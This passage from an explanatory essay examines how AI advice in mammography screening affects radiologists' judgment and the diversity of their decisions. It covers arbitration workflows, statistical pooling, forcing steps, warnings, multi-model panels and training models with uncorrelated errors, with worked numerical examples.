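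*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans of 50,000 women from two British screening centres to test replacing the second human reader with AI. Unlike Berger and colleagues, who simulated the tiebreaker, its researchers had 22 readers arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it, following their usual procedure. Long-term follow-up also let the researchers see which women later developed cancer.

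Screening with the AI as second reader was no worse than screening with two human readers at detecting cancer or clearing healthy women, within a margin of 5%, and it took less work. That margin is wide for a cancer screening programme. Arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also showed the tiebreaker problem in practice by overruling the AI when it had correctly flagged some women whose cancers were found before or at their next screening.

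A larger study, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 past mammograms from two countries and four equipment makers. When AI served as one of the two readers, results were at least no worse than those of the original human pairs, and the human readers' workload fell by 30% to 44.8%.

Those savings may be smaller in practice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that studies of past data can underestimate how many disagreements need arbitration. Readers may also behave differently when they know their partner is an AI. A radiologist might read less carefully if she expects the AI to catch her mistakes. An arbitrator who knows which opinion came from the AI is no longer judging the case independently.

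A screening programme that puts finding cancers ahead of saving work can keep both human readers and add the AI as a third. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service that did this in two pilots and then in routine use, covering about 28,800 cases. After two people had read a scan, the AI could flag it for another review. The extra reviews found 24 more cancers, an increase of 7%, and led the service to call back 70 more women. The AI flagged about 11% of scans in the pilots, which was more than the staff could review in routine use, so the service raised the threshold for flagging, which reduced the share to 7.4%. Because the AI can only add call-backs in this workflow, it can't cause the readers to miss a tumour unless they start to rely on it.

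### Pooling by formula

Statistical pooling uses a fixed formula instead of a tiebreaker. The radiologist and the AI each estimate the probability of cancer without seeing the other's estimate, and the formula combines the two. As with numerical estimates, the formula should give more weight to more accurate sources and less to those that repeat another source's errors.

Suppose half the scans in a test set show cancer, and for one scan the radiologist estimates a 90% chance of cancer and the AI estimates 30%. If both give accurate probabilities and their errors are independent, the formula multiplies their odds, 9 to 1 and 3 to 7, to get 27 to 7, or a 79% chance of cancer. The combined estimate is above 50% because the radiologist is more certain than the AI.

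But suppose she is overconfident, and only 70% of the scans she rates at 90% show cancer. The correct odds are then 7 to 3 times 3 to 7, which is even, but the formula makes cancer look likely. To correct for this, the hospital needs many past cases with known answers, and it has to estimate the formula again whenever the AI or the staff change. In a screening programme, the formula must also account for how rare cancer is.

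This need for data is the main practical drawback. Berger and colleagues point out that two existing methods, a statistical model by Steyvers and colleagues and a weighted combination by Zöller and colleagues, require complex weights and a lot of training data. Simple majority votes need neither and are surprisingly hard to outperform. A formula can also produce a decision that no person made, since a combined probability between the radiologist's and the AI's may fall on the AI's side of the threshold.

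With yes-or-no answers, pooling often gives the same result as the tree. If errors are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability *p* is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0.85 for a person who is right 70% of the time and 1.39 for an AI that is right 80% of the time. Because the AI's weight is larger, pooling its answer with one person's always gives the AI's answer. Two people who agree have a combined weight of 1.69 and outvote the AI, as in the tree. If the AI improves to 90%, its weight rises to 2.20, and it takes three people to overrule it. A hospital that tracks these weights would notice when its AI had become too accurate for a single tiebreaker to be enough.

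The hospital must also decide whether to show radiologists the individual votes or only the pooled result. The votes help indicate how likely the result is to be right. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a majority of 14 independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. Two such judges who agree are right just as often as that 8-to-6 majority, because only the margin matters when judges are independent and equally accurate. But large panels often split even when they are reliable. With 20 judges who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two judges dissent in about 61% of cases. A radiologist who took every such split as a warning would doubt many results that are almost certainly right.

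## Changing the advice to keep people thinking and differing

The workflows above protect a radiologist's judgment by hiding the AI's answer from her, at least until she has decided. Many hospitals will want her to see it sooner, and nobody can use a chat assistant without reading its replies. In these cases, a designer can still change what the advice contains and what the user must do before accepting it. These changes mainly affect whether each user thinks for herself. Keeping colleagues from all making the same mistakes usually requires changing who sees which advice.

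### Steps that force thought

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these steps to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and rules that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Designers of AI advisers later borrowed the idea. For example, a system might require a radiologist to explain why its answer could be wrong before she can accept it. Recording one's own judgment before seeing the advice is another such step.

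In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But the steps that reduced it most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, so radiologists might look for ways to skip them. The steps also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people consulted the chat assistant less, so forcing steps may give the least help to the people most likely to defer to AI.

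These steps protect people's judgment, and protect variety only as a side effect. If two radiologists independently follow a tool's mistakes 40% of the time instead of 60%, the share of mistakes they both repeat falls from 36% to 16%. However, everyone who still follows the tool when it is wrong makes the same mistake.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which doesn't have to recommend anything. The person names a possibility, such as a diagnosis of a benign cyst, and the system lists the evidence for and against it. The system may also rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which to explore.

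*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a version of AI advice that shows the weight of each piece of evidence, normally defined as the logarithm of how many times more likely a finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a ragged edge is three times as likely in a cancer as in a benign growth, its weight in favour of cancer is ln 3 = 1.10. If a lack of change since last year is half as likely in a cancer as in a benign growth, its weight is ln 0.5 = −0.69. In two experiments, people who saw evidence in this form decided more accurately and relied less on wrong advice than people who saw a predictive model's recommendation with an explanation, but they were slightly more prone to under-reliance.

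*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also gave people evidence for and against each option, but found no significant improvement in their decisions, perhaps because the participants engaged little with the evidence. People can also turn the evidence back into a recommendation. A radiologist who sees both weights above can add them to get 0.41 in favour of cancer, then accept the total without thinking about either finding.

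Showing people evidence may even reduce the variety of their decisions. In *From Evidence to Decision*, participants who were shown evidence focused more on it than on their own background knowledge. That may help a novice, but if ten experienced radiologists all work from the same list of findings, they may all miss a tumour whose signs aren't on the list, even if one of them would have recognised it unaided.

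### Alerts that mark a hard case

An AI system can alert a radiologist that people often misread scans like the one she is viewing, without telling her what the scan shows. This gives her a reason to look again without an answer to copy. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, people became more accurate when they were shown selected pairs of apartments, which similarly pointed them to estimates to reconsider without giving a price.

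If the alert appears whenever the tool disagrees with the radiologist's recorded yes-or-no decision, it reveals the tool's answer, because only one other answer exists. An alert that depends on the scan alone avoids this.

The alert can also increase errors on scans it doesn't mark. Suppose it marks a fifth of scans. Without it, radiologists would misread 30% of those scans and 10% of the rest, or 14% overall. With it, they take more care over the marked scans and misread only 20% of them, but they relax on the others and misread 13%, which raises the overall error rate to 14.4%. A shared alert threatens variety less than a recommendation does because it doesn't push people towards one answer, but it may lead everyone to relax on the same scans.

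### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

A warning is easier to add than any of these designs. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated predictive tool. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue as positive or negative for a made-up disease, according to whether most of the cells were dark or light. The first 60 images came with the AI's label. The AI mislabelled all 10 images in which 60% of the cells were one colour and 40% the other, and labelled the other 50 correctly. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI, including five of the kind it had got wrong.

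In the first experiment, one group of students was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, participants were recruited online. Some got a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and others got no warning. The third experiment also had a group that got the warning but never had AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

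| Experiment and group | People | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: told "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| First: told "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| First: told nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| Second: warned | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| Second: not warned | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| Third: warned | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| Third: not warned | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| Third: warned, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

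(Figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.)

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups given accuracy figures did not differ significantly from each other. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

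The second experiment supports warnings more clearly, with a significant overall difference between the groups. In the third, warned and unwarned users of the AI did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still see some protection there, because after the AI was turned off, unwarned users did significantly worse than people who had never had it, while warned users did not. But that doesn't show that warned users did better than unwarned ones, and the direct comparison is inconclusive.

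The second and third experiments used the same warning, so we can roughly pool their results, giving more weight to the more precise one. On that basis, the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points afterwards (5 to 18). The warning probably helps, but most of the harm remains. In the third experiment, people misclassified 4% of these images without the AI and 32% with it, even after a warning.

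Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases had no significant effect in either experiment. In the first two experiments, people also classified new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. Information about errors did not significantly change these classifications, and about half or more of them went in the same direction as the AI's earlier mistakes.

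Knowing how often the AI errs doesn't seem to be enough. In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true rate of 17% than the other groups' estimates of 27% and 35%, yet this group made the most errors. They needed to know which images the AI got wrong. A hospital that has tested its tool could warn users, for instance, that it often misses tumours in dense tissue, though these experiments didn't test such a warning.

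The task was also easy, so people could usually ignore the AI without losing much accuracy. A radiologist who reads harder scans might respond to a warning by rejecting correct advice that she needs. In the third experiment, though, the warning took away little of the AI's benefit. On images with 40% dark cells, where the AI was right, people without the AI misclassified 13%, warned users 5% and unwarned users 3%. Like forcing steps, warnings protect judgment somewhat, but they protect variety only to the extent that fewer people copy the same mistake.

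### Several advisers at once

A hospital might show its radiologists advice from several AIs in case one is wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this approach with 348 people recruited online in Japan. Each person judged 50 profiles in one of three tasks: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. People recorded an answer, saw advice from the AIs one after another, and gave a final answer. In the main experiment, 260 people saw advice from one, three or five AIs.

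Each adviser was a small decision tree that predicted exactly 35 of the 50 profiles correctly. GPT-4o turned the main factors behind each prediction into a short explanation, so the advice read like a chat assistant's, but people could not converse with the adviser.

People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final answers were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one AI and 68% with three. Both differences were significant, but panel size had no significant effect in the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. This doesn't show that five are worse than three, since each group had only about 30 people.

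Agreement within the panel had a much larger effect than the panel's size. The table covers panels of three and the cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's. It also gives rough values, based on group averages, for d′ (how well people told right advice from wrong) and c (their tendency to reject advice).

| Task | Panel of three | Followed a right majority | Followed a wrong majority | d′ | c |
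|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| | Split 2–1 | 46% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| | Split 2–1 | 31% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| | Split 2–1 | 37% | 35% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

When all the AIs on a panel agreed, people were much more willing to follow the panel but hardly better at telling when it was right. Some of the extra deference made sense, because panels were more accurate when they agreed. Unanimity also raised people's confidence, while a single dissenting AI lowered it and made them more cautious.

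In panels of five AIs, advice improved accuracy when the panel split four to one, but not significantly when it split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. A simpler explanation is that a three-to-two split provides little information. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters, so the majority in such a split is right no more often than a single adviser.

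Whether people felt pressure is less clear. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the effect of agreement as a mix of conformity and sensible use of a majority. Average ratings of pressure ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of 18 correlations between switching and either perceived pressure or the AI's perceived intelligence, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. In a second experiment, giving three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

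### Agreement among similar models

A panel of similar models is a problem because people respond to its agreement as if it were strong evidence. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the figure Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models. One simple way to produce this correlation is for all three to give a common answer in 56% of cases and answer independently in the rest. The table compares this panel with a single adviser and with three independent ones. It assumes that a person follows advice at the rates Tsuchiya and Baba found in the income task, and that her first answer is unrelated to the advisers' errors.

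| | One adviser | Three similar advisers | Three independent advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers are unanimous | – | 72% of cases | 37% of cases |
| Their unanimous answer is right | 70% | 75% | 93% |
| She gives up a right answer for a wrong one | 15% | 18% | 10% |
| She gives up a wrong answer for a right one | 41% | 58% | 51% |

(The third row covers cases where her first answer is right, and the last row cases where it is wrong.)

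The similar advisers agree about twice as often as independent ones, but their agreement is little more reliable than one adviser's answer. She abandons more right answers after consulting them than she would with a single adviser. She also corrects more of her mistakes, mostly because she defers to them more. Giving this panel to every radiologist in a hospital would therefore make their decisions more like those of one model, even though each radiologist would have the impression of consulting three.

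Sasahara and colleagues consider the opposite problem, which is that good, independent advisers often disagree. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side, and compare how often this happens with how often the majority is right. Division and a correct majority both become more likely as the panel grows. If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, division eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. This happens at 6 advisers if each is right 60% of the time, 14 at 70%, and 32 at 75%.

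The 80% comes from comparing two rates. If each adviser is right with probability *p*, adding one multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly √(4p(1 − p)) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly *p*. At 80%, both factors are 0.8. At 70%, they are 0.92 and 0.7, so near-unanimity disappears much faster than wrong majorities. The comparison doesn't show when to stop adding advisers, because the majority keeps getting more reliable as more are added.

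When advisers tend to make the same mistakes, they disagree less often and are all wrong more often. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers are visibly divided in 95% of cases and all wrong in about one case in 20 million. With moderate dependence, the simulated panels were divided in 82.5% of cases and all wrong in about one in 2,000. With stronger dependence, they were divided in 63% of cases and all wrong in one in 66.

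They suggest that a system should tell users how much disagreement to expect, show the margin of the vote, and keep a minority's warning visible if it concerns a serious risk. For a mammogram, this would mean showing that one AI out of five suspects cancer even if the combined answer is "no recall". The paper is theoretical, so experiments are still needed to find out which presentation helps people most. A panel of AIs can protect a radiologist's judgment by showing her real disagreement, but it can protect variety across radiologists only if its models err on different cases or different people see different panels. Tsuchiya and Baba drew a separate random panel for each participant, but they didn't measure whether participants erred on the same cases.

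### Different advice for different people

Fügener and colleagues, who warned that shared advice erodes knowledge that people have and the AI lacks, proposed personalising the advice. One way is to give each radiologist advice only on the kinds of cancer she is weak at spotting. Suppose Anna misses 10% of cancers that show up as calcium specks and 40% of those in dense tissue, while Beth misses 40% of the calcium-speck cancers and 10% of the dense-tissue ones. The AI tool misses 20% of each kind, the two kinds are equally common, and all errors are independent.

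| Advice, which the radiologists follow fully | Each radiologist misses | Both miss the same cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4% |
| Tool for both, on every scan | 20% | 20% |
| Tool for Anna on dense tissue, for Beth on calcium specks | 15% | 2% |

This protects judgment and variety, since each radiologist still reads the scans she is best at without AI advice. But the hospital needs enough of her unaided readings to know where she is weak, and her weaknesses may change.

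Personalising by taste or past behaviour is easier but less effective. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) applies an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek to film recommendation systems. People know things that help predict whether they will like a film, such as how they felt about the trailer, but the platform learns much of this only if they report it. Likewise, an adviser that learns from a radiologist's records can't supply what she noticed but didn't write down.

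Personalised advice may also fail to keep people as different as they were. Matz and colleagues also compared AI agents' choices with people's own, which is a fairer test than comparing them with the random picks described earlier. A generic agent's choices were less distinctive than people's by 2.2 standard deviations. The researchers distinguish between preserving people's relative positions and preserving their actual level of distinctiveness. A personalised agent could give the person with the most unusual taste the most unusual choices and still move everyone towards what is popular.

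A simpler option is a setting that makes a chat assistant offer less typical suggestions. For a story or a marketing idea, this does little harm, because an unusual suggestion need not be worse. But if everyone turns the setting on, they may all get the same unusual suggestion, as happened when Ballestero and colleagues told copies of one model to differ. Having the model list many valid options and draw one at random worked much better. For a question with a right answer, an unusual suggestion is usually less likely to be right. A radiologist could still use the setting to see rarer diagnoses after considering the common ones, but not to decide which diagnosis is right.

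### When varied advice makes someone's advice worse

Deliberately varying the advice usually means that some people don't get the best advice available. Take the ten radiologists from earlier who estimate a tumour's width. Each radiologist's own estimate has an error variance of 1, and each moves 80% of the way towards the advice. The hospital has a good tool with an error variance of 0.25 and a worse one with 0.5, and all errors are independent.

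| Advice | Error variance of one radiologist | Error variance of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the good tool | 0.20 | 0.164 |
| Five see each tool | 0.20 or 0.36 | 0.124 |
| Everyone sees the average of the two tools | 0.16 | 0.124 |

Giving the radiologists different tools cuts the error variance of their average estimate by about a quarter, because the tools' errors partly cancel. But it raises the error variance of five radiologists by 80%, so when the hospital sends a scan to one radiologist at random, the expected error variance rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Patients therefore benefit overall only if the hospital sends fewer than a third of scans to a single radiologist and averages the group's estimates for the rest.

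The gain also depends on the two tools making different errors. If the correlation between their errors is above about 0.35, the ten people's average is less accurate when they are split between the tools than when everyone sees the good one. At a correlation of 0.56, the average under the split has an error variance of 0.187, so both the group and the five people with the worse tool are less accurate than if everyone had seen the good one.

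The objection to giving someone worse advice has little force if the hospital averages all the estimates, because no patient then depends on the radiologist with the worse tool. It is much stronger if that radiologist decides alone, because her patients bear a risk for the sake of a group average that never benefits them. The same objection applies when an investor or a job seeker consults an adviser for herself and gets worse advice to keep the crowd's decisions varied, which she would probably not agree to if asked.

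The last row of the table shows that the sacrifice is often unnecessary. As long as people move the same share of the way towards any advice they see, showing everyone the average of the two tools' advice gives the group the same result as splitting the group between the tools, and every radiologist does better than with the good tool alone. A hospital that knows how accurate its tools are should normally combine them before giving anyone advice.

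Giving people different advice is easier to justify when nobody knows which version is better, as with the two treatments whose early results misled doctors. Trying both can reveal a mistake that uniform advice would hide. This amounts to an experiment, so the hospital should obtain consent and stop once one version proves worse.

Designers may also be able to vary the advice without making any of it worse on average. Tsuchiya and Baba found 30 to 36 decision trees for each task that were equally accurate but often disagreed about individual profiles.

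### Training models that fail on different cases

Cohen and colleagues ask how to produce such models when only one dataset is available. They measure joint failure, the chance that every model gets the same case wrong. If several hospitals each follow a different one of the models, joint failure is the chance that all of them get the same woman's scan wrong.

Models can fail together because their training data say too little about a case. They can also fail because of chance choices made during training, which depend on a number called the random seed. Training again on the same data with a new seed can fix only failures due to the seed. Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns learning methods whose predictions depend mostly on the seed. With the seed fixed, such a method gives the same prediction on a case after learning from a fresh dataset, with probability at least 1 − ρ. If one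 training run errs on the case with probability *q*, which must be below one half, then for most datasets the chance that *k* runs with different seeds all err on it is at most:

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

"Most" means a share of at least 1 − √ρ. For example, if *q* is 10% and ρ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of datasets, three runs will all err together at most 2.7% of the time. A method this stable can still produce variety because, if the data hardly affect which cases a model gets wrong, the seed must, and a new seed gives a new set of mistakes.

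Methods this stable need a great deal of data, roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend splitting the data unless one needs stability for other reasons. Models trained on separate parts err independently on any given case, but each is weaker because it has learned from less data. Suppose a model errs on a certain scan with probability 10% if it learns from all the data and 20% if it learns from a third. Three hospitals that share one model all fail on this scan 10% of the time, while three with separate models all fail 0.8% of the time. But a majority vote among the separate models errs 10.4% of the time, so a hospital that takes a vote gains nothing from splitting. A woman who visits only one hospital faces a 20% chance of error instead of 10%, which raises the same question of fairness as giving some radiologists a worse tool.

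No training method can make up for missing data. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a rare kind of tumour. A training set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and then every model trained on that set may miss the tumour, however many there are. Lowering this chance to 1% takes about 4,600 scans, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the chance that all the models fail together can't shrink any faster than this as the training set grows.

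These results are purely mathematical and cover only yes-or-no classification by models alone. Cohen and colleagues leave models that share a pretrained component, as many chat assistants do, to future work. A hospital that wants its second reader's tool to catch what the first reader's tool misses would need to know whether the two vendors trained on scans of different women, which it can't tell from different brand names or equally good accuracy figures.
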